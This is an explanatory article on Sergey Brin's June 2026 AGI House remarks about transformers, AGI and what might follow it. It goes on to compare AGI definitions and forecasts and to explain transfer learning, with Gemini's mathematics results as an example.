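# Sergey Brin's June 2026 remarks on the path to AGI and what comes after it

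## What Brin was asked and what he answered

Sergey Brin founded Google with Larry Page in 1998 and now works mostly on Gemini, the company's main family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 3 June 2026 AGI House, a meeting place for AI entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley, published a video in which he takes questions from an audience. Several were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. Brin guessed that something close to the models companies already build could reach AGI. When someone asked what Google's next big bet would be after AGI, he had no answer.

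Two days later, Search Engine Journal, a trade site for the search industry, ran the story as *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* (2026). Brin never said this. The site's writer, Roger Montti, had combined Brin's answers to two questions that came almost fifteen minutes apart and reversed their order. "Not Beyond It" also sounds like a statement about the limits of the technology, but the questioner had asked what Google would build in a society that already had AGI. The site later changed the headline to *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not What Comes Next*, which is closer to the exchange but still omits that the question was about what Google would build.

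### Some terms

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its output is from the right one, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM) learns in this way to predict text, and often images, sound and video too. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Gemini is a family of LLMs. Nearly all leading LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

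Superintelligence, sometimes called ASI, means AI far more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because it is better only at chess. AGI is harder to define because people often mean different things by it. Brin mentioned two definitions during the session.

### The session at AGI House

Rocky Yu founded AGI House in 2023 in a mansion in Hillsborough, California. Yara (2026) puts its value at $68 million in *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦"*, a nearly complete Chinese write-up of the session. AGI House grew out of NeoGenesis, a technology community started by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and hosts weekly talks, hackathons and social events. Brin was an early visitor, and in 2023 The Verge named him, Karpathy and the musician Grimes as guests who helped build its reputation. He returned on 2 March 2024 and talked about Gemini 1.5 Pro, then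 a new model, according to the transcript *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024).

The 2026 visit opened a "Build Day" for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Yu first asked about Brin's comeback, and Brin replied that people exaggerate how much his presence has helped Gemini. Yu then gave the microphone to the audience, who asked about designing cars with AI, how to keep up with the models, and Google's role over the next twenty years. The video runs for 28 minutes, and CEOInterviews.AI, which hosts a transcript titled *Sergey Brin: Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026), lists twelve questions. Nobody had prepared questions or answers, and ITBear's *谷歌布林回归首谈AI* (2026), a Chinese news item, notes that Brin often used words like "guess", "feel" and "maybe". His remarks are good evidence of how he thinks about these matters when pressed, but much weaker evidence of what Google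 plans.

A profile of Brin on the CEOInterviews.AI page *Sergey Brin on artificial intelligence* dates the AGI House event to June 2026. Another profile on the same site, attached to *Short Preview of Sabrina debating AGI with Google founder Sergey Brin* (2026), gives June 2025, which cannot be right because Brin talks in the video about Gemini Omni, a model that Google introduced in May 2026.

### The question about transformers

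Nineteen minutes into the video, someone asked, "Do you believe transformers are sufficient for AGI?" Brin said he had asked himself this many times. That remark is in Yara's account but not in the passage Search Engine Journal printed; the two versions otherwise match. He said transformers had been "weirdly flexible", since Google now uses them for images and video as well as text, which goes beyond what their designers had in mind. He added that they had changed along the way, and gave the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of input. He then gave the answer that made the headline, "could something close to that be AGI? I would say yes." He called this "just my guess", based it on how much transformers had already evolved, and repeated that today's versions differ from the one in the original paper.

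The audience member had asked whether transformers are enough, and Brin answered that some relative of the transformer might be. He did not say how close a relative, so his answer could hold even if AGI required a good deal of new invention. His only argument was that the design has already stretched a long way, so it may stretch further. He gave no date and did not name Gemini as the system that would reach AGI first, although Search Engine Journal wrote that he could envision Gemini achieving AGI. The summary above the CEOInterviews.AI transcript also makes him sound more certain, using "believe" for what he had offered as a guess.

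### The question about what comes next

The other exchange came earlier, four and a half minutes in, before Brin had said anything about a path to AGI. According to the CEOInterviews.AI transcript, the questioner said that Google had spent two or three decades building infrastructure to connect people with information, and was now building the intelligence with Gemini. The questioner assumed that progress would continue, citing the scaling laws, which are the observed regularities in how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Supposing that the field had solved intelligence, the questioner asked, "What's your next big bet for the AGI society, like agent-native society?" An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, and an agent-native society is presumably one organised around agents. The questioner suggested that the next bet might be new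 infrastructure for connecting information and data, or something beyond that.

Brin called it a great question and restated it as "What's sort of next after we hit AGI?" He said everybody was focused on accelerating the growth of AI at the moment. He then went through the industry's waves, from the web and internet search to mobile, which he called "another pretty big explosion", and now AI. On what comes after AI, he said "Boy" and told the questioner that if you could answer that, you would "have a fantastic company on your hands".

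The transcripts of this answer differ only in small ways, but one difference matters. Just before he listed the web and mobile, Brin said "I guess you're right", which ties the list to the questioner's description of Google as a builder of one infrastructure after another. Search Engine Journal cut those words when it tidied up the speech. It also left out the question and told its English readers only that someone had asked what comes after AGI, so the exchange appeared to be about the future in general. Yara reduced the question to a single line about what the next wave of infrastructure will look like once intelligence has been solved, so Chinese readers saw an exchange about industry.

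### What the answer can bear

Brin's remark "what comes after that? Boy" has at least three possible meanings. He may have meant that he has no next business in mind, that he sees no technical route from AGI to anything more capable, or that nobody can forecast the world after AGI.

The exchange fits the business reading best. The questioner asked for a bet and suggested infrastructure. Brin listed industries in which Google has made its money or hopes to, and ended with a company that does not exist yet. Every sentence of his answer makes sense if he was wondering what could follow AI as AI followed the smartphone.

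Nothing in the exchange supports the reading that Brin thought there was no technical route to superintelligence. Nobody asked whether there was one, and he did not raise the question or say that superintelligence is impossible. When the next speaker asked him to define it, he said it means being smarter than humans, and disputed only the speaker's suggestion that it would also have to solve a notorious class of mathematical problems. He later described himself as "deep into self-improvement game", meaning getting AI to help build better AI. People in the field commonly treat this as a way past human level. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists it as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among agents. The essay came out five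 months after the talk, so it cannot show what Brin had in mind in June, but it would be odd for him to have meant that no route exists while he was working on one of these.

Brin's remarks weakly support the reading that no forecast is possible. He said with good humour that he did not know the answer, but his joke about the fantastic company only works if somebody might find it before everyone else does. He had made a similar point about difficulty on a podcast in May, when he called the effects of continued AI progress "a very complicated treadmill to think through". In neither remark did he claim that the future after AGI is unpredictable in principle.

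The headline still has some basis. When Brin restated the question, he dropped both "bet" and "society", which left it broad enough to cover everything that might happen after AGI. Anyone who heard only that sentence and the "Boy" at the end would come away with roughly what Montti wrote. But in between, Brin listed the web, mobile and AI as industries, which narrows the subject again. The body of the Search Engine Journal article is more careful than its title. Montti notes the comparison with earlier technology waves and reports that Brin identified no successor to them. He then adds his own suggestion that nobody may know what follows AGI until somebody has built it.

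Google's Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, might have taken the question differently. McDowell (2026) reports that he told an audience at Stanford that his 2010 pitch to investors had two steps: "Solve intelligence", then "Use it to solve everything else." In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in February, Hassabis discussed fusion or solar breakthroughs, transformed medicine and eventually travel to the stars. These are uses for AGI, whereas the AGI House questioner had asked what Google would build next. Someone can have many uses in mind for a technology without knowing what industry will succeed it.

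### Brin's place at Google

How much weight the remarks deserve depends partly on who made them. Brin retired in 2019 to sit in cafés and study physics, and later said he had been "spiraling" before he went back to work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*. In a May 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Brin said that he had stopped working about a month before COVID arrived, soon realised he would not be able to sit in cafés, and started going to the office once people could. That same month he said that "anybody who's a computer scientist should not be retired right now", a line that Kantrowitz (2025) put at the top of the interview in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. Brin also sits on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to STVP (2025),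 a Stanford entrepreneurship programme that hosted him in December 2025.

At AGI House, someone asked Brin how his job differed from those of Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who were leading the work on Gemini. He called himself a "rabble rouser". In Yara's fuller account, Kavukcuoglu organises the teams and is responsible for the results, while Brin prods them, asks whether they are really doing what they say, and reminds them of priorities and ideas they have neglected. Brin admitted this can be disruptive.

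Reporting from later in the summer supports his account. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters story that relies on two people familiar with the remarks, reported that Brin had spent recent months urging key AI staff to go all in on Gemini while Alphabet tried to close the gap with rivals. It added that he had also worked to motivate staff after OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT jolted Google in 2022. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes to the Google DeepMind teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and a week later The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) described Hassabis as the laboratory's chair. Brin was therefore speaking as a well-informed insider with a very large stake in the outcome, but he was not presenting a company forecast, and by his own account other people run the work.

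When asked in June to picture Google in three years, Brin joked that the questioner had lowered the bar. He then said that the Gemini team was looking inward and spending much of its effort on using tools to build tools. His examples, in Yara's account, were AI that monitors training runs and AI that generates training data. This focus on the near term helps explain why he had no answer when asked about life after AGI. He said that everybody, which included him, was busy accelerating AI. By October he was saying that Google had started on the "treadmill" of self-improvement, according to a Business Insider report relayed by ITHome in *谷歌布林重磅发声* (2026).

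It also explains why he dwelt on coding, since a model that writes better code can do more of the work of building its successor. Brin admitted that Google had been "a little bit late on really focusing deeply" on code. He praised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for coding tasks that run overnight and recommended Google's own Gemini 3.5 Flash for its speed. Sina's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said much the same on the *Hard Fork* podcast, describing Google's models as competitive in overall intelligence but behind on coding by agents and on long tasks.

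### One talk, several stories

News outlets covered these 28 minutes quite differently. Search Engine Journal focused its article on AGI and on convergence, Brin's word for tasks that once needed separate models moving into one general model. Brin had been asked about Google's next big move in AI for science, but the article presented convergence as his answer to a question about "the next big thing", which made a remark about research tools look like a general prediction.

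The Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes based its headline, *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (Liang, 2026), on Brin's answer to a question about world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change. Brin said that if AGI has to do everything a person can do, it must be able to understand and interact with the physical world. He did not contrast the physical world with language, and he named no such requirement for the other definition he offered, AI that can improve itself.

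ITBear led with Google's late start on code and its bets on the physical world and a self-improvement flywheel. The item mixes Brin's statements with its own commentary, including a passage on whether prediction amounts to understanding. It also names superintelligence as the stage after AGI, an answer Brin did not give but that readers could easily attribute to him. Both ITBear and DigiTimes wrongly billed the event as his first public appearance or public question-and-answer session since he returned to Google two years before. He had given two interviews in May 2025 and the Stanford talk in December, and he was already back at work when he visited AGI House in 2024, roughly two years before this visit.

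ITBear also changed Brin's account of how he defines AGI, which affects what "a path to AGI" means. It reported that he used to define AGI as AI that improves itself and has since adopted the wider definition, AI that can do anything a person can. In the English transcript, he gives self-improvement as his own view in the present tense, then says of people who hold the wider definition that "probably those people are more correct".

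## Two definitions of AGI and the dates attached to them

Brin gave two definitions of AGI near the end of the session, when an audience member asked how world models could help reach AGI. His own definition was AI that "can actually improve itself". The wider one, which he thought was probably more correct, was AI that can do anything a person can. He called these "two different things" in the exchange that Search Engine Journal printed.

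According to the timestamps in the CEOInterviews.AI transcript, this came about five minutes after he guessed that something close to a transformer could be AGI, and almost twenty minutes after he had no answer for what follows it. He didn't say either time which definition of AGI he meant.

### Why neither definition implies the other

A model that works entirely inside a data centre would meet Brin's own definition if it could propose changes to its own design, write the code, run the experiments and produce a more capable successor that does the same. It would fail the wider definition because it could not load a dishwasher, as it would have no robot arms and no training in controlling them. Its successors might learn robotics. The wider kind of AGI would then be a product of the self-improving kind and would arrive later, perhaps much later, since robots need hardware and practice as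 well as good software.

A system that could do whatever an ordinary adult can do would meet the wider definition of AGI but not Brin's own. It could cook, drive, keep accounts and learn a new job in a few weeks. It would not speed up an AI laboratory's progress, because ordinary adults do not know how to improve neural networks, and most would not reach the frontier of the field even with training.

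That result depends on the word "ordinary". If "anything a person can do" means anything that any human can do, it includes the work of the best AI researchers, so a system that meets the definition can do AI research. The wider definition then comes close to including self-improvement, though the research might yield little if computing power ran short or the easy gains had already been made. If the standard is a typical person, the definition leaves self-improvement out. Brin did not say which standard he meant.

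In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also separate the two ideas. They use "Recursive AI" for a system that carries out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and say that it could arrive before or after AGI. Their third term, "Replacement AI", covers systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, which their definition of AGI leaves out. Brin's wider definition also includes the physical world, so it is closer to their Replacement AI than to their AGI. His own definition is similar to one in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes a scale on which a system reaches the "AGI" level when it shows sustained, autonomous self-improvement across a varied set of tests.

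### What researchers would count as AGI

Most researchers who define AGI compare AI with people, but they choose different people and different tasks. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do at that level.

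| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
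| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. On each task, the system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means only people fluent in English. The system must be able to learn new skills. Physical abilities make it more general but are not required, so the dishwasher is irrelevant. The self-improving model would qualify if it could also do most other cognitive work. The generalist that adds nothing to AI research could still qualify, because a system only has to reach the level on most tasks and AI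 research may be one of the exceptions.

It is much easier to get enough evidence to reject a claim of AGI than to accept one. Morris and colleagues would reject it if testers found tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To accept it, they would want the system to pass a very high share of the tasks in a broad benchmark that testers keep extending. They did not build this benchmark or set the pass mark. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid allows only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five. In May 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing tests still fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

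Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but the match is not exact. For reading an X-ray, the standard in the levels paper would be the median radiologist, while the median human cannot read one at all. Genewein and colleagues also tie their standard to today's humans, because people with better tools, including AI, would otherwise keep raising it. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. One of their examples of what AI can now do is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If they are right, the first AGI will be at the median human's level in its weak areas and far above it in its strong ones.

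Hassabis's definition is more demanding. VentureBeat reported that in May 2025 he said AGI should be capable of the range of things the best humans in history did with the same brain architecture, and named Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. On the levels grid this would fall somewhere between Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. He also wanted AGI to be consistent enough that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in it, whereas at the time one person could find a hole in minutes.

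In February 2026 he proposed what is now called the Einstein test, described by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Success would be impressive evidence of originality, but failure would be harder to interpret. Existing models were trained on many texts about relativity, so a developer would have to train a new one on old texts alone. Those are a small fraction of what current models are trained on, so the new model might fail for lack of data.

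Hendrycks and colleagues tried to turn the question into a number. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. The list has ten parts:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
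- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The total can hide a zero like that one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, goes further and objects to the equal weights. He doubts that a system which can retain nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, even if it earns high marks for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the weights are a choice,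 and different weights would put GPT-5 nearer to AGI or further from it without any change in the model.

### How the choice moves the date

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, an author of both the levels paper and *From AGI to ASI*, has forecast dates for two definitions of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that his minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Both forecasts are his, so the gap comes from the definitions rather than from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. His test resembles Hassabis's in that a system would have to pass all the typical tasks,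 and teams with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

Brin and Hassabis gave their best-known forecasts together in May 2025, when Kantrowitz asked them whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities, a less demanding definition than the one Hassabis had given on stage. Neither Axios nor VentureBeat reported a definition from Brin. The two men may therefore have disagreed very little about the technology, since a less demanding definition would be met sooner.

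Hassabis has since moved his date earlier. In May 2026 he broadly expected AGI around 2030 but saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In June he told an audience at Stanford that it was three to five years away, give or take a year, according to the Chinese news site The Paper. By October he was saying two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis still meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and still proposed the Einstein test. He does not seem to have relaxed his definition, so he probably moved the date because he changed his view of how fast AI is progressing.

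Hassabis's October forecast and Legg's give similar years but use different definitions of AGI. Hassabis now expects something close to Legg's full AGI around the time by which Legg gave minimal AGI an even chance of arriving. Legg made his forecast earlier and may also have changed his mind.

Others think AGI may already be here. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, attributed that view to the company's president, though his own wording was more careful. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

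OpenAI's charter defines AGI more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition at the Exceptional level, two above Competent. An earlier agreement with Microsoft also made AGI a contractual term, and the two companies reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. In the remarks that Siegler quotes, Brockman did not measure Astra against either standard. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from Australian specialists. A similar argument had begun around the start of the year, after the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra rejected this in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

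AGI in Brin's sense is harder to date because self-improvement comes in degrees. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that the field was seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. Brin's AGI had already arrived when he spoke at AGI House if that is enough, but not if AI must run the whole research cycle without people, as Recursive AI would.

### Which AGI Brin's remark was about

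If AGI means AI that improves itself, the process that leads beyond AGI has already begun when AGI arrives. The technical answer to "What comes next?" is then the better AI that the first one builds. Nobody would know how far the process would go, and each round might bring less improvement than the one before, but someone who held this definition would know the next technical step. That is a further reason to take Brin's "Boy" as a remark about business.

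On the wider definition, a system with the abilities of an ordinary adult could stay at that level until somebody found a way to improve it, so a route beyond AGI would need a separate argument. The order could also be the reverse of what the questioner assumed, with AI improving itself well before it matches people at everything else. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, and AI research may be one of them.

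The definition also changes how much Brin was claiming for transformers. Self-improvement mostly requires code, mathematics and experiments on computers, and he could point to their good record in the first two. The wider definition, doing anything a person can do, also requires physical ability. Brin made his guess before calling this definition probably more correct, and he did not say afterwards whether the guess still held.

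## How one model comes to do many tasks

Brin based his guess about transformers on how many tasks they had already taken over, a trend he had described in his earlier answer about AI for science. He said of Google's scientific systems that "all of these things are converging to the same general models". He found this exciting and said he would not have predicted it at the outset. He attributed part of the convergence to transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. According to the CEOInterviews.AI transcript, he said that training on code can help with mathematics and vice versa, and that learning to process images might help a model with geometry problems written as text.

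Some of Brin's colleagues had been aiming at convergence for years. In a conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leads, said that an earlier Google project called Pathways set out partly to explore a single model that could do many things. Brin was probably surprised by how well the idea worked rather than by the idea itself, which was already familiar at Google.

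### One sequence, one set of parameters

A model can handle text, code and images together because its developers first convert all of them into tokens, the small units that the network takes in. For text, a token is a word or part of a word, so "unfolding" might become "un", "fold" and "ing". Code is text, so it is split the same way. For images, a common method is to cut the picture into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers, the same length as the list that represents a text token. The network then receives one long sequence, and its layers apply the same operations at every position, whether it holds text, code or part of an image.

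The model learns from all this material by predicting the next token. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. Training uses the errors on a page of Python, a proof and a captioned photograph to adjust the same set of parameters, although in a mixture-of-experts model each token adjusts only some of them.

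Because the parameters are shared, the model can reuse what it has learned. To continue a line of code correctly, it has to keep track of which brackets are still open, as it does in algebra. If part of the network already tracks brackets in code, training on algebra can connect to that part instead of building a second bracket counter. Researchers call this kind of internal pattern a feature. Features form during training because they reduce the error, without programmers putting them in by hand.

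Training on one task does not always help with another. Let *a* be the gradient of the error on coding, a list of numbers giving how fast that error would rise if each parameter increased. Let *b* be the same list for mathematics. A small training step on code changes the parameters by −η*a*, where η is a small positive number. To a first approximation, the error on mathematics then changes by −η(*a* · *b*), so it rises if *a* · *b* is negative.

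The product *a* · *b* is positive when the two tasks require similar changes to the parameters, so practice at coding reduces the error on mathematics. When the tasks are unrelated, the product is close to zero and coding practice has little or no effect on mathematics. When the tasks require opposing changes, the product is negative and coding practice makes the model worse at mathematics, which researchers call negative transfer.

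A model with enough parameters can learn two tasks if developers train it on both, even when neither task helps with the other. So a user who sees Gemini write code and prove theorems cannot tell whether training on code improved the proofs. To find out, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included code, then give both the same mathematics test.

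Google also had a reason to merge its models that was independent of transfer. Dean recalled arguing in a half-page memo that the company was splitting its best ideas and computing power across several teams. Oriol Vinyals, another of the leads, said it was clear early on that one model with all that computing power would surpass many of the separate models in Google's products. A general model may overtake a specialist simply because the company spends far more on it.

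Merging capabilities into one model can also weaken some of them. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google AI Studio and hosted the conversation, was surprised by how much effort it takes to add a capability, because developers often have to make up for losses elsewhere. Koray Kavukcuoglu answered that the models still have an "insane amount of capacity" and that current ones are not much bigger than those of three or four years ago. He was more cautious about whether learning transfers between text and video when a model is trained on both. "The hope, of course, is that everything transfers", he said, adding that the team seemed to see this with every iteration.

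In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick said that Google used to train about eight models for text, speech, music, images and video. Gemini Omni is a single model that can do all of these jobs, without a router passing requests to specialized models. At launch, Google released only its video editing because its other outputs were not yet state of the art.

### From specialists to Gemini at the Mathematical Olympiad

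The International Mathematical Olympiad shows how a general model replaced specialist models at Google. Contestants, who have not yet started university, try to solve six problems worth seven points each in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the two specialised systems that Google used on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them by searching through possible steps. It then trained on each proof that Lean verified, which prepared it for harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine, a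 program that deduces consequences from a formal description of a figure. For the 2024 geometry problem, it proposed adding a point to the figure, which created the similar triangles that the proof needed.

People translated the contest problems into formal language. The two systems then solved four of the six and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but the slowest solution took three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

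A year later, an advanced version of Gemini solved five problems perfectly and scored 35, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. It used Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before answering.

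The seven extra points are a rough measure of progress because the problems change every year. The changes in method are more informative, since Gemini needed neither a translator nor a proof checker. But Google had also prepared it for the contest with extra training on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, access to a collection of good solutions, and general hints about Olympiad problems. The result is strong evidence that one general model can take over work that once needed specialists, but much weaker evidence for transfer, because Gemini had trained on mathematics directly.

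The 2024 specialists were also built partly with Gemini. A Gemini model translated AlphaProof's training problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model based on Gemini. AlphaProof started from a pre-trained language model, so it may have gained from transfer while remaining a specialist.

In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI to achieve a perfect score at the maths Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Open research problems can still show how far the best models have come, which the contest no longer can. Google had two notable results on such problems in late 2026.

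One was the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture, which dates from 1957. The problem is to find how many light sources are enough to illuminate the whole surface of any solid without dents. Mathematicians had shown that 14 are always enough. Google researchers proved with the help of Gemini 4 Carbon that eight are enough, according to *Google Gemini 4助解近70年數學難題 證明8道光可照亮任意三維凸體* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Eight is the lowest possible number because a cube needs that many.

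The other result, published on 2 December, concerns number systems called quadratic fields. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but in many quadratic fields this rule fails. Each field has a class group, which measures how badly the rule fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a series of predictions about these groups. One was that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields contain, on average, exactly two elements whose fifth power is the identity. Mathematicians had known the corresponding result for three since 1971 but could not even show that the average for five was finite.

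An internal version of Gemini 4 proved the prediction in a 191-page paper. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator and that Lean verified the main theorems. A companion paper shows that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by three, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

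These results support Brin's remark that Google's main models can be state of the art in mathematics. However, the Cohen–Lenstra proof came from Gemini working inside Cogentic, a system that coordinates many agents, with help from a mathematical agent called Aletheia 2. Google DeepMind (2026) explained in February that it built the first Aletheia because material on advanced mathematics is scarce, which often leaves general models with a superficial understanding and prone to inventing things. Aletheia therefore checks its own solutions for flaws, revises them and searches the literature. Even so, most of its answers were wrong when its developers tried it on 700 open problems, as suggested by The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

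Much of the specialisation has moved from the model into the software around it. In 2024 AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, and in 2026 Lean checked a general model's output. The reasoning of language models is hard to verify, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions in its account of AlphaProof, so a checker remains valuable. Luong and Lockhart said Google was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry after Gemini had outscored them.

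### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

Google trains Gemini on both code and mathematics, so Gemini's record cannot settle Brin's claim about them. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems alone.

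Some copies learned by imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. A larger model wrote out solutions, Huan and colleagues kept those with correct final answers, and the copies learned to reproduce them. Another copy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions to the same problems and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives scores out of 100 for the original model, the copy that imitated long chains of reasoning, and the copy that learned from rewards.

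| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
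| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The programming scores test the "vice versa" in Brin's claim. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised them by 10.9 points, while imitation on the same problems lowered them by 7.8. Both copies became far better at mathematics, so the effect on programming depended on how they learned it. Instruction-following scores barely changed after reinforcement learning but dropped by 27 points after imitation.

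Other rows are harder to interpret. The planning score rose to between 65 and 70 with every method Huan and colleagues used. Part of this jump may come from learning to answer questions in a set format, which the original model had not yet learned to do. Losing that ability may explain the collapse on HaluEval. Models normally answer that test with yes or no, and the score of 2.3 is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that many answers were not in a usable form.

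The paper's main measure, the Transferability Index, divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies the result by 100. The reinforcement-learning copy scored about 80 for other reasoning tasks, but planning accounts for roughly 87% of its relative gain on those tasks because its starting score in planning was so low. The programming result is better evidence of transfer, even though the gain is smaller.

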